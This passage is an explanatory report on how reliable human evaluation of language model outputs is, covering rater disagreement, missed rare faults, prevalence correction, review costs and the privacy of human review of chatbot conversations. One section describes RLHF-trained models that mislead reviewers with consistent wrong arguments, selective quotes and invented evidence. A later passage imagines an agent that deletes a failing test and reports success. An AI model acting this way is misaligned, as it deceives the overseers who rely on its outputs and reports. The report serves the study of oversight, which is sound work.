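Medical studies of language models often use small panels of similar specialists. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers. In 51 of them, all the judges were clinicians from a single specialty, and at least 22 had only one or two judges. Researchers can't measure agreement between judges when there is only one. Five-point scales were the most common format, and subjectivity was the limitation researchers named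 most often.

The labels on those scales also cause confusion. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies didn't define the qualities they rated. Yang and colleagues also note that clinicians sometimes scored qualities such as how easily a patient would understand an answer. A kidney specialist's training helps her spot a dangerous instruction about drinking water, but it may also make it harder for her to notice a word that patients don't know.

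### How the form of the question changes the result

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tried six ways of asking people about the same eight texts. Four language models had each answered a question about a paragraph from a research institute's internal website, and the researchers picked the best and worst of each model's 20 answers. Four groups of five people then judged the texts, each group in a different format:

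- scores on a five-point scale
- a yes or no for each quality
- a choice between two texts, for every possible pair
- a choice of the best and worst text in a set of four

The other two methods, written comments and interviews, ran alongside these.

GPT-4 came first overall in all four formats and Mistral 7B came last. Llama 2 beat Luminous Base for second place in three formats but lost to it when people compared pairs. So the format didn't change the order of models that were far apart, but it may have changed the order of two that were close. Each format had its own five participants, so the change could also be due to the people. Popp and colleagues say that five per format is too few for meaningful comparisons between models.

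The choice of texts may have mattered more than the format. GPT-4's best answer was generally not the favourite and often lost to other models' best answers. GPT-4 won overall because its worst answer was much better than their worst answers. Comparing only the best answers would have led to a different conclusion in any of the formats.

The interviews revealed problems that the scores could not. Nine of the 20 participants found it hard to decide whether a text was "honest", partly because they couldn't know what its author intended. Others weren't sure whether to judge how well a text answered the question or how faithfully it reproduced the original paragraph. Participants who used different criteria could give the same text very different scores, and more precise scales wouldn't prevent this.

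Participants also complained that qualities such as readability and fluency overlapped. Kumar's experts seem to have had similar trouble. For eight of the nine components in one scheme, an expert's ratings of the other components predicted more than 90% of the variation. A long form can therefore seem to produce many separate findings when the raters have made only one or two judgements and repeated them.

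### When a repeated evaluation gives a different answer

High agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee that a new panel would reach the same conclusion. Repeating the evaluation tests this directly. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three evaluations of computer-written text, each of which other researchers had repeated twice. The repetitions closely followed the details of the original experiments, but in all three cases one agreed with the original and the other contradicted it.

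In one study that was repeated twice, people ranked three kinds of explanation for a fact-checker's verdict by how well they covered the important points. The kind that came first in the original study came first again in one repetition and last in the other. In another study, also repeated twice, people compared summaries of basketball games. Summaries from a simple program that fills in templates came last for grammar, coherence and conciseness in the original study and one repetition, but were at the top in the other.

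Huidrom and Belz chose these cases because the repetitions had contradicted each other, so they aren't evidence of how often repetitions fail. The correlations for the fact-checking case also come from only three systems, and a random ordering of three will match the original one time in six. But someone who had read only the original basketball study would have had no reason to doubt that the template program belonged in last place.

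It's hard to say which result to believe. The researchers used language models as a tiebreaker, and their ratings supported the original result each time, but that helps only if the models are good judges of the quality in question. Mistakes in the analysis can also contribute to the disagreement. For the fact-checking study, the program used to calculate the original scores was no longer available, and two teams that tried to recalculate them from the raw answers got different numbers. Publishing each rater's labels and the code that combines them would remove at least that source of doubt.

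### Careless, hurried and AI-assisted raters

Some disagreement comes from careless rating rather than the difficulty of the task. A rater paid by the task earns more by clicking quickly. Suppose that careful raters would have a kappa of 0.65 with each other, but a fifth of the labels come from people who flag outputs at random, about as often as everyone else. Both labels for an output will come from careful raters only 64% of the time, and kappa will drop to about 0.42. A team that saw this figure might rewrite a good rubric when it should be replacing some of its raters.

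Raters can also appear to agree because they answered carelessly. In the childbirth study, the 120 women who had asked the questions also scored the answers, and all of them gave DeepSeek 3 out of 5 for both satisfaction and usefulness. They may all have found the answers middling, or they may have chosen the middle of the scale without much thought. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

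Raters who use chatbots pose a similar problem. Suppose three of five raters paste each output into the same chatbot and copy its verdict. Their ratings will almost always match, so the majority verdict will be the chatbot's. The team will have two human opinions and one chatbot opinion counted three times, but will think it has five human opinions. If the chatbot runs on the model under review, the model is in effect grading its own outputs.

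A team can catch raters who click at random by mixing in outputs whose correct label the team already knows. This works less well against raters who use AI, since a chatbot may label the easy test outputs correctly. Test outputs that chatbots are known to misjudge would work better. Asking raters to justify their labels by pointing to a specific part of the output would also help, although a chatbot can write reasons too.

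Honest raters also take shortcuts when they are tired or short of time. In Popp's experiment, comparing every pair of texts took an average of 61 minutes, compared with 26 for scoring them one by one. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious, and some resorted to skimming. The five clinicians in the kidney study each had to make about 11,000 judgements, 44 for each of 252 answers. At ten seconds per judgement, that would take 31 hours, not counting time spent reading the answers.

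A strict time limit is likely to cause shared errors as well as random ones. Suppose a reply makes four factual claims that take three minutes each to check, and a rater has five minutes. She can check one claim and has to judge the rest by how plausible they sound. Other raters with the same limit will probably do the same, so a fluent false claim may get high scores from all of them. Adding raters under the same limit won't reduce these shared errors, but giving fewer raters more time might.

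### Noise or difference of opinion?

Researchers who want one correct label for each output usually treat disagreement between raters as noise, and try to reduce it with clearer rubrics, training and adjudication (having someone decide disputed cases). Others argue that raters often disagree because people want different things from a model, and that a single label hides this.

The kidney study applied the first approach thoroughly. Before scoring began, the researchers used clinical guidelines to list the essential content and important errors for each question. The clinicians had 90 minutes of training and then practised on 30 answers to other questions. They discussed any practice answer if they disagreed about its safety or if their scores for accuracy or empathy differed by two or more points. After that they worked alone, and the researchers kept any differences between their ratings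 instead of asking them to reach agreement.

Training clearly doesn't make raters interchangeable. Fleiss' kappa for safety was high, at 0.854, and the reference list of errors presumably helped, but a single clinician's reliability for empathy was only 0.552. The experts in the childbirth study had also practised together, yet they agreed poorly about the safety of standard answers. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison, so neither shows how much training improved agreement.

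Rubrics improve agreement most when they replace a question about someone's mind with a question about the text. Raters can answer "Did the supporter ask the person to say more?" more consistently than "Did the supporter understand?" But the new question also measures something different. A chatbot can ask three questions in a row, ignore the answers, and still score well on a rubric that counts questions.

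A rubric can also produce agreement by settling a disputed question in advance. If the rubric includes a rule that a chatbot should never agree to be a user's partner, raters who follow it will give the same low scores to any chatbot that agrees. Their consistency shows that they can apply the rule, but it isn't evidence that they or anyone else think the rule is right. These scores may be what a developer wants when checking whether a model follows company policy, but reporting them as people's opinions of the model would be misleading.

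Adjudication works better for disagreements about facts than for disagreements about judgment. If two reviewers disagree about whether a reply states the wrong fee, a third can look it up, but if they disagree about whether a reply to a grieving user was too blunt, the third can only add her own opinion or announce a policy. If the reviewers instead discuss the case until they agree, the more senior or more stubborn one may win. The original labels are worth keeping in either case, because the disagreement won't appear in the final ones.

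A team can test whether disagreement is noise or a consistent difference between raters by giving them some of the same outputs again a few weeks later. A rater who contradicts her own earlier labels is adding noise. If she repeats them and still differs from her colleagues, she either has a different opinion or understands the rubric differently, and asking for her reasons will usually reveal which. Without repeat labels, noise and consistent differences are hard to separate. In the cancer study, general differences between questions and in doctors' strictness left 40–60% of the variation in scores unexplained. That remainder could have come from inattention or from firmly held views about particular treatments.

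Strictness is the easiest difference to correct. If every rater scores the same outputs, the team can subtract each rater's average from their scores before comparing them. This works for rankings but not for a question like "what share of answers is good enough for clinical use?", where the strict doctor's higher standard is part of the disagreement. For HopeAI, the three cancer doctors disagreed on that question in 64% of cases.

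If the differences are real, the average score is a poor summary. Four raters who all give a reply 3 out of 5 have the same average as two who give it 1 and two who give it 5, but a developer should react differently to the two cases. Reporting the spread of scores would be better, as would checking whether the raters who gave low scores share a trait, such as their age, country or reason for using the chatbot.

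Measuring opinion also takes a different kind of panel. Five trained raters may be enough to decide whether a reply breaks a clear rule. But if three of five people find a reply too blunt, the 95% interval for the share of the wider population who would agree is about 23% to 88%, even if the five were chosen at random from that population.

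## Which faults do careful reviewers miss?

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right, because they can all miss the same fault. Five reviewers might all pass a legal summary that cites a nonexistent court case. Adding a sixth won't help if she has no more reason than the others to look the case up.

To measure reviewers' accuracy, a team needs outputs with known faults. It can use questions that other readers have settled without a time limit, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. In both kinds of test, experienced people who were trying hard have missed a large share of the faults.

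### When a model learns to win approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to write what people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also makes its errors harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two small models, one to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, and the other to write short programs. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

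The table shows reviewers' sensitivity, which is the share of wrong outputs they did not approve. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Imitation of people's verdicts on similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Passage questions | Imitation of Chatbot Arena votes | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

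Reviewers' approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the worst case, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of answers to questions about a passage, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which revealed the error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, quoted the passage selectively and invented more believable evidence. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, and some faulty programs passed them all.

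The reviewers put no less effort into checking the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the passage model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled reviewers far less often.

These were small models even for 2024, and the time limit was severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The programming signal also came close to building in the result, because the researchers had noticed that reviewers write simple tests and so rewarded programs for passing simple tests. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a training signal has the same weaknesses as the reviewers, but it doesn't give a rate to expect from current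 models. As the researchers point out, a developer who spot-checks a few outputs to see whether training worked can be fooled in the same way.

### Checking with a model's help

Also in 2024, OpenAI tried giving reviewers a model-written critique to work from. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and record what each bug did. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

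The researchers' main explanation was that contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone. Some also didn't know the programming libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked unaided. They also reported more trivial or non-existent problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

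In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

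Models have improved a great deal since then, but experts still seem to miss many errors in model output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, perhaps because omissions are harder to notice than false claims. The number of planted errors was probably small, at 26 if twelve experts judged each one, as they did each correct assessment.

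The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the model's. They did so in 21% of 312 cases where the model was wrong, and *EduPanel* counts 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, as misdirected by the error. So although the experts often failed to object to a bad assessment, they rarely adopted it.

Help works best when it points reviewers to evidence they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court filings, not model outputs, against a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, which implies a rise from about 88% to 94%, and they took over 25% less time per requirement. The gain was largest for checking the balance of a debt, where errors fell by 62%. Whether a filing supports the stated balance has a definite answer, so these gains may not carry over to less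 clear-cut questions, such as whether an argument is sound.

### Faults that are not visible on the page

A careful reviewer can't see that a dose in a model's answer is wrong if she doesn't know the right one. Reading more slowly doesn't help, because the answer doesn't contain the information she needs. Unless she looks it up, she has to judge the answer by how it sounds. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citations strongly shape how people evaluate a model's answers and can mask factual errors. Citations are especially misleading because they make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

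Careful reviewers can also miss faults that involve widely separated steps in a long transcript. An agent might delete a failing test early in its work and report an hour later that all tests pass. Each step can look ordinary on its own, and only a reader who connects them will see the fault. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of 50,000 words takes over three hours to read once. Reviewers in the CriticGPT study needed most of an hour for short pieces of code, with no other files to consult.

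The number of transcripts a team needs to review therefore depends on the share of flaws its readers catch. Mohl and colleagues assumed that readers catch 80% of flaws when they arrived at a figure of about 75 transcripts. If readers caught only 44%, like the experts in *EduPanel*, the team would need about 135 to rule out the same flaw rate.

Some faults are visible only when conversations are compared. Suppose a chatbot advises men to ask for a salary of £45,000 and women with the same experience to ask for £42,000. Either figure is reasonable by itself. A reviewer could read hundreds of these conversations without noticing the gap, because real users also differ in their jobs, cities and experience. To find it, the team has to send the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's sex and compare the average figures for men and women. A slight tendency to side with the user is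 also hard to see, because nearly every reply that does so can be defended by itself.

### Why people overlook rare faults

Reviewers can also miss a plainly visible fault because they have stopped expecting one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

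People seem to miss targets more often as the targets become rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

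Experts also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when they read the same 100 scans in a single session.

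*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people see rare targets less well or demand more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items did not change significantly, but their threshold for saying "yes" rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker.

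The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, but raters who label chatbot replies usually get no such feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe other experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback, and rarity had the opposite effect. As one category became less common, people widened it to include borderline cases. A rater who rarely sees insulting replies might therefore start flagging merely curt ones, and her team could mistake these false alarms for a real increase in insults.

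There is little evidence from text. In *Hacking The Human*, participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition, but people in that condition saw only about three attacks each, and according to the security company Kaspersky, the participants were 33 students. Spotting a malicious email is also a different skill from spotting an invented quotation in a well-written reply.

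Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste, because people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. It found that such misses could be readily reduced, which suggests that raters should at least be able to go back and change a label. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions may help more than letting raters change labels.

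A majority vote can miss more faults than the average reviewer does. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used data from students who classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting can't correct an error that all the voters share, and these students all leaned towards "not cancer".

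### What reviewers' errors do to a measured rate

Suppose a fault occurs in 0.5% of 10,000 replies, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. She catches 35 of the 50 faulty replies and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,950 sound ones. She therefore flags about 1.3% of all replies, more than twice the true fault rate, and about three-quarters of her flags are wrong.

If the team knows her sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards:

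true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01345 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00345 / 0.69, which is 0.5%.

The correction is unreliable when faults are rare, because it subtracts the expected share of false alarms from a flagged share that is only slightly larger. If the team assumed that the reviewer's specificity was 99.5%, it would estimate a prevalence of 1.2%. If it assumed 98.5%, the estimate would be negative. To limit the error from this source to about 0.1 percentage points, the team would have to test her on roughly 20,000 replies known to be sound. With a sample of 1,000 replies, chance alone gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the prevalence itself.

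The formula fails when a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. Such a reviewer flags sound and faulty replies equally often, so the flags don't help tell them apart. If the sum is below 1, a higher flagged share means fewer faults. The sum was probably below 1 for reviewers of the trained passage model in the study by Wen and colleagues, since they caught only 35% of wrong answers and misjudged most answers overall.

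A correction also requires error rates measured under the same conditions as the review. If a team measures sensitivity in a test where half the replies are faulty, the result may be too high for live traffic, where faults are rare. Sensitivity can also change with the model. Suppose two versions both write faulty programs 40% of the time, and reviewers' specificity is 90% for both. If sensitivity falls from 70% for the old version to 52% for the new one, as it did for programs in the 2024 experiment, the flagged share will fall from 34% to 27%, and the team will think the new version is better.

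### Reading the flagged outputs again

A second reading by a specialist solves most of the problem of false alarms. In the example above, she would read only the 135 or so flagged replies out of 10,000. If she judges them all correctly, she confirms 35, or 0.35% of the total. The team then corrects only for missed faults, dividing 0.35% by the first reviewer's sensitivity of 70%, which gives 0.5% again. An error of a few points in the sensitivity now has little effect on the estimate.

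A second reviewer won't find the 15 faults that the first reviewer missed unless she also reads some of the unflagged replies. A random sample of 200 unflagged replies would probably include none of the 15, so second readings are a slow way to measure a reviewer's sensitivity to a rare fault.

Evidence that a second reviewer catches more faults is mixed. In OpenAI's test, an unaided second contractor found serious fault with only 6% of "flawless" answers, though nobody knows how many actually had serious faults. In visual search, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that using two searchers reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in one experiment but not in another. A specialist who knows something the first reader didn't should be more useful than another reader with the same training.

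### Planting known faults

A team can estimate sensitivity directly by mixing outputs with known faults into the reviewers' ordinary work. It needs a fair number of these planted outputs and has to leave them out of the final count. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for her sensitivity runs from about 48% to 85%. In the example with a second reading, the estimated prevalence could then range from 0.4% to 0.7%, before allowing for chance in the sample.

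The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by people were typically harder to spot than the model's own bugs that reviewers had already caught. The caught bugs are an easy set by definition, so natural bugs that nobody noticed may be just as hard to spot as the inserted ones. A team that plants only difficult faults will underestimate its reviewers and overcorrect, and planting obvious ones will make it overestimate them.

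Planting errors can also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Adding a single block of displays, half containing a T, helped about as much as scattering displays that all contained a T through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. If reading text works the same way, planting wrong dates will do little to help a reviewer notice invented quotations.

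Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt at seven remedies, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* found no gain from planted cases over having two people read each scan.

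Epping and colleagues had 290 users of a medical labelling app look for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the cells that needed labels in every condition. Raising the share of cancerous cells among those with known answers from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. The researchers also reduced misses without raising that share, by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no, adjusting the answers using the cells with known labels, and pooling nine adjusted answers per cell. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%, whereas a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. A team reviewing text could ask raters how likely a reply is to be faulty, though blood cells differ greatly from chatbot replies and the adjustment needs plenty of known examples.

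### More time and better tools

Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the rare-target effect in visual search. Extra time seems more likely to help when readers have too much to read, as they did with a 5,000-token passage and a three-minute limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell from their study how many more errors the same people would have caught in half an hour. The 50-minute code reviews suggest that time alone isn't enough when a reader doesn't know the relevant library.

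Looking up factual claims can help reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that many say they check AI output, for example against other online sources. These self-reports don't show how many errors people find. A team that pays reviewers could require them to link to the source that settles each factual claim, so that a second person can check it.

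Tools can still give false confidence if the reader chooses an easy test. The students who reviewed programs could run the code, but they still approved 48% of the wrong programs after training. These programs worked on the simple inputs the students tried but failed on others. Someone who already has a thorough set of tests should use it before asking a person to read the code.

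## What does human review cost, and whose conversations may be read?

Reviewers find more faults when they have enough time and the right knowledge, and both cost money. Suppose a company pays people $50 an hour to read a million conversations, at three minutes each. (This and later calculations use assumed reading times and hourly rates.) The work would take 50,000 hours and cost $2.5 million. If the company instead drew 1,000 conversations at random and had three people read each one, the work would take 150 hours and cost $7,500.

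A million conversations is a small part of a large chatbot's traffic. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If each of them had just one conversation a week, reading them all would take 45 million hours a week, or about 1.1 million full-time staff, and cost $2.25 billion a week.

User ratings cost a company almost nothing, and a spot check of 50 conversations takes two and a half hours, or $125. The price of a systematic sample depends mainly on how rare the fault is and who has to read the outputs. The table uses the earlier rule that the standard error should be a quarter of the prevalence. It assumes a contractor takes three minutes per output at $50 an hour and a specialist takes 15 minutes at $200 an hour.

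| Prevalence of the fault | Outputs to read | One contractor per output | One specialist per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | $360 | $7,200 |
| 1% | about 1,600 | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 | $40,000 | $800,000 |

Detailed forms and long outputs raise the price further. At ten seconds per judgement, the five clinicians who scored 252 answers about kidney disease would have needed about 155 hours in total. At $200 an hour, that is $31,000, or about $123 per answer. Having a specialist read a 50,000-word agent transcript once would cost about $670.

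A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between reading more conversations and having more people read each one. Suppose *k* people score each of *n* conversations, and their errors are independent. The squared standard error of the average score is

(*V*(outputs) + *V*(errors) / *k*) / *n*

where *V*(outputs) is the variance between conversations and *V*(errors) is the variance of a single rater's errors. If both variances are 1 and the team can afford 3,000 readings, three readings of each of 1,000 conversations give 0.00133. One reading of each of 3,000 conversations gives 0.00067, which is half as much. For estimating an average, then, new conversations are a better use of money than repeat readings, though the team still needs some repeats to find out how well its raters agree.

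The cheaper design has a cost that doesn't appear in the budget, because it opens 3,000 conversations to a stranger instead of 1,000.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox reported on the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations for a project. He drew on leaked documents and interviews. A contractor reads a user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation, and summarises what she thinks the user wants. She then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* gives the rating scale as one to seven.

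According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors earn over $50 an hour to review ChatGPT's replies. They mark replies down for flattery, too many emojis or claims to human experience, such as "as a chef", but don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a reply was true. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, which would make it hard to compare scores from different months.

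OpenAI uses Project Lily to improve its models. The company's safety reviews are separate and cover cases such as users who seem to be planning to hurt someone. Project Lily isn't designed to measure how common a behavior is, because contractors compare several replies to the same prompt, and the user may not have received any of them. To estimate how often ChatGPT flatters people, OpenAI would need contractors to judge a random sample of the replies users received.

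Even a workforce of this size can read only a tiny part of the traffic. If 500 contractors worked 40 hours a week and spent ten minutes on each prompt, they would review 120,000 prompts a week, or one for every 7,500 weekly users. Their pay would total $1 million a week.

Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little, especially from short texts. Contractors are told to escalate any prompt that contains personal information or raises a possible safety concern.

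Some prompts come with a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they may live. This gives contractors some of the context that outside raters usually lack. A contractor who knows the user is a nurse can better judge whether an explanation was too simple. But a job, a town and an unusual hobby may be enough to identify someone without a name. Removing such details protects the user but can also hide faults. If a filter deletes a date of birth, for example, reviewers can't tell whether the chatbot got the person's age wrong.

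Some of the users evidently didn't expect a human reader, because they asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review, the company didn't answer. After 404 Media published its article, OpenAI pointed to a page that says people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few users were likely to see it.

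Other companies also use human reviewers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it has people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Google's privacy page for Gemini states that people may review some saved chats.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that it misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The claims are untested, but the figure is at least possible, since 120,000 prompts a week would be over six million a year.

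### What companies have to tell users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 13 requires a company collecting people's personal data to tell them its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data (or at least what kinds of recipient), how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. Article 12 requires this information to be easy to find and in plain language. Neither article specifically mentions human readers, so the adequacy of a notice depends largely on whether an ordinary user would understand from a phrase like "to improve our models" that a stranger may read her conversation.

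The most relevant official guidance comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, including OpenAI, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. As ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* explains, the Commission told companies that informing people afterwards doesn't make up for using their data without telling them first. It also said that companies shouldn't rely on notices that are hard to find or not directed at users. By that standard, an old help page is a poor defence if nothing in the product led users to it.

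Removing names before contractors see the text doesn't necessarily end the duty to inform users. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty applies when an organisation collects the data. As Constantin notes, the test is whether that organisation can identify the person, even if the recipient can't. OpenAI would then have to inform users about contractors who can't tell whose prompt they are reading. But the case involved an EU agency passing coded comments to a consultancy, under the privacy rules for EU institutions. Applying it to ChatGPT is Constantin's inference, though a reasonable one, because the GDPR has very similar wording.

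Regulators have also objected to vague privacy notices. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority ruled against the chatbot company Character.AI, partly because its policy said only that user data "may be used to train and improve" its models. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that users could have thought the company was already training on their conversations, which it wasn't. A notice can therefore break the rules by implying that a company uses more data than it does, as well as by disclosing too little. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office examined ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and found imprecise language and privacy information scattered over several documents. All ten have made or promised improvements, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026).

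Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had lacked valid consent for some of its uses of personal information and hadn't adequately informed people. According to Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings*, the investigation examined ChatGPT as it was in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period.

Most of these findings are about training, but a company that reads conversations only to evaluate a model is still using personal data. It also has to inform people and have a legal basis. If it relies on "legitimate interests", it has to show that the reading is necessary, and the UK regulator expects developers to consider less intrusive methods. A sample-size calculation is useful evidence of how much reading is necessary, since a company that needs only 1,600 conversations to measure a fault will struggle to justify opening 160,000.

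In December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that users' AI agents can access. The Commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of model training. The statement doesn't mention contractors who read conversations, and no regulator appears to have announced a case about Project Lily.

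### Conversations missing from the frame

Privacy rules and settings determine which conversations can enter a sampling frame. The setting that lets OpenAI use conversations is on by default for individual users and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Edu customers. Individual users can turn it off, delete conversations or use temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't use for training.

These exclusions aren't random. People are more likely to hide a conversation about an illness or an affair than one about a recipe, and business accounts probably contain far more contracts and internal code than personal ones. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about intimate matters and 1% of those contain a fault, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall prevalence is 0.19%. If privacy choices remove half of the intimate conversations and a tenth of the others, the prevalence among the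 remaining conversations is 0.15%. Even a random sample of those will, on average, underestimate the overall prevalence by about a fifth.

The team can partly correct this if it knows how common each topic is in all traffic, perhaps from an automatic count that doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. Giving intimate conversations their true weight of 10% brings the estimate back to 0.19%. But this assumes that the missing intimate conversations are like the ones that remain. If 3% of the missing ones contain the fault, the true prevalence is 0.29%, and the team can't detect the difference from the sample.

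Timing also affects which conversations can be sampled. According to Tom's Hardware, switching off the setting doesn't apply to older chats, and a deleted conversation may already be in a dataset. A sample drawn the same evening will include conversations that users delete the next day, while one drawn a month later will not. If people tend to delete conversations that are embarrassing or in which the chatbot behaved badly, the later sample will make the model look better. Comparing a fresh sample for a new model with an old archive for its predecessor could therefore be misleading, even if reviewers used the same rubric for both.

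A clear notice about human review would probably lead more people to opt out, and those who stayed might write more guardedly, so the evidence would represent ordinary use less well. If a company kept the notice obscure to avoid this, the people in its sample would be there only because they didn't know their conversations might be read. The company could instead pay volunteers to share their conversations, though they may behave differently when someone is watching. Business customers can sometimes do the review themselves. The bank in the earlier example can sample its own chatbot's logs, subject to its duties to its customers.

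### Reading summaries instead of conversations

The main alternative is to let a model read the conversations and show people only a summary of many at once. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, called Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps:

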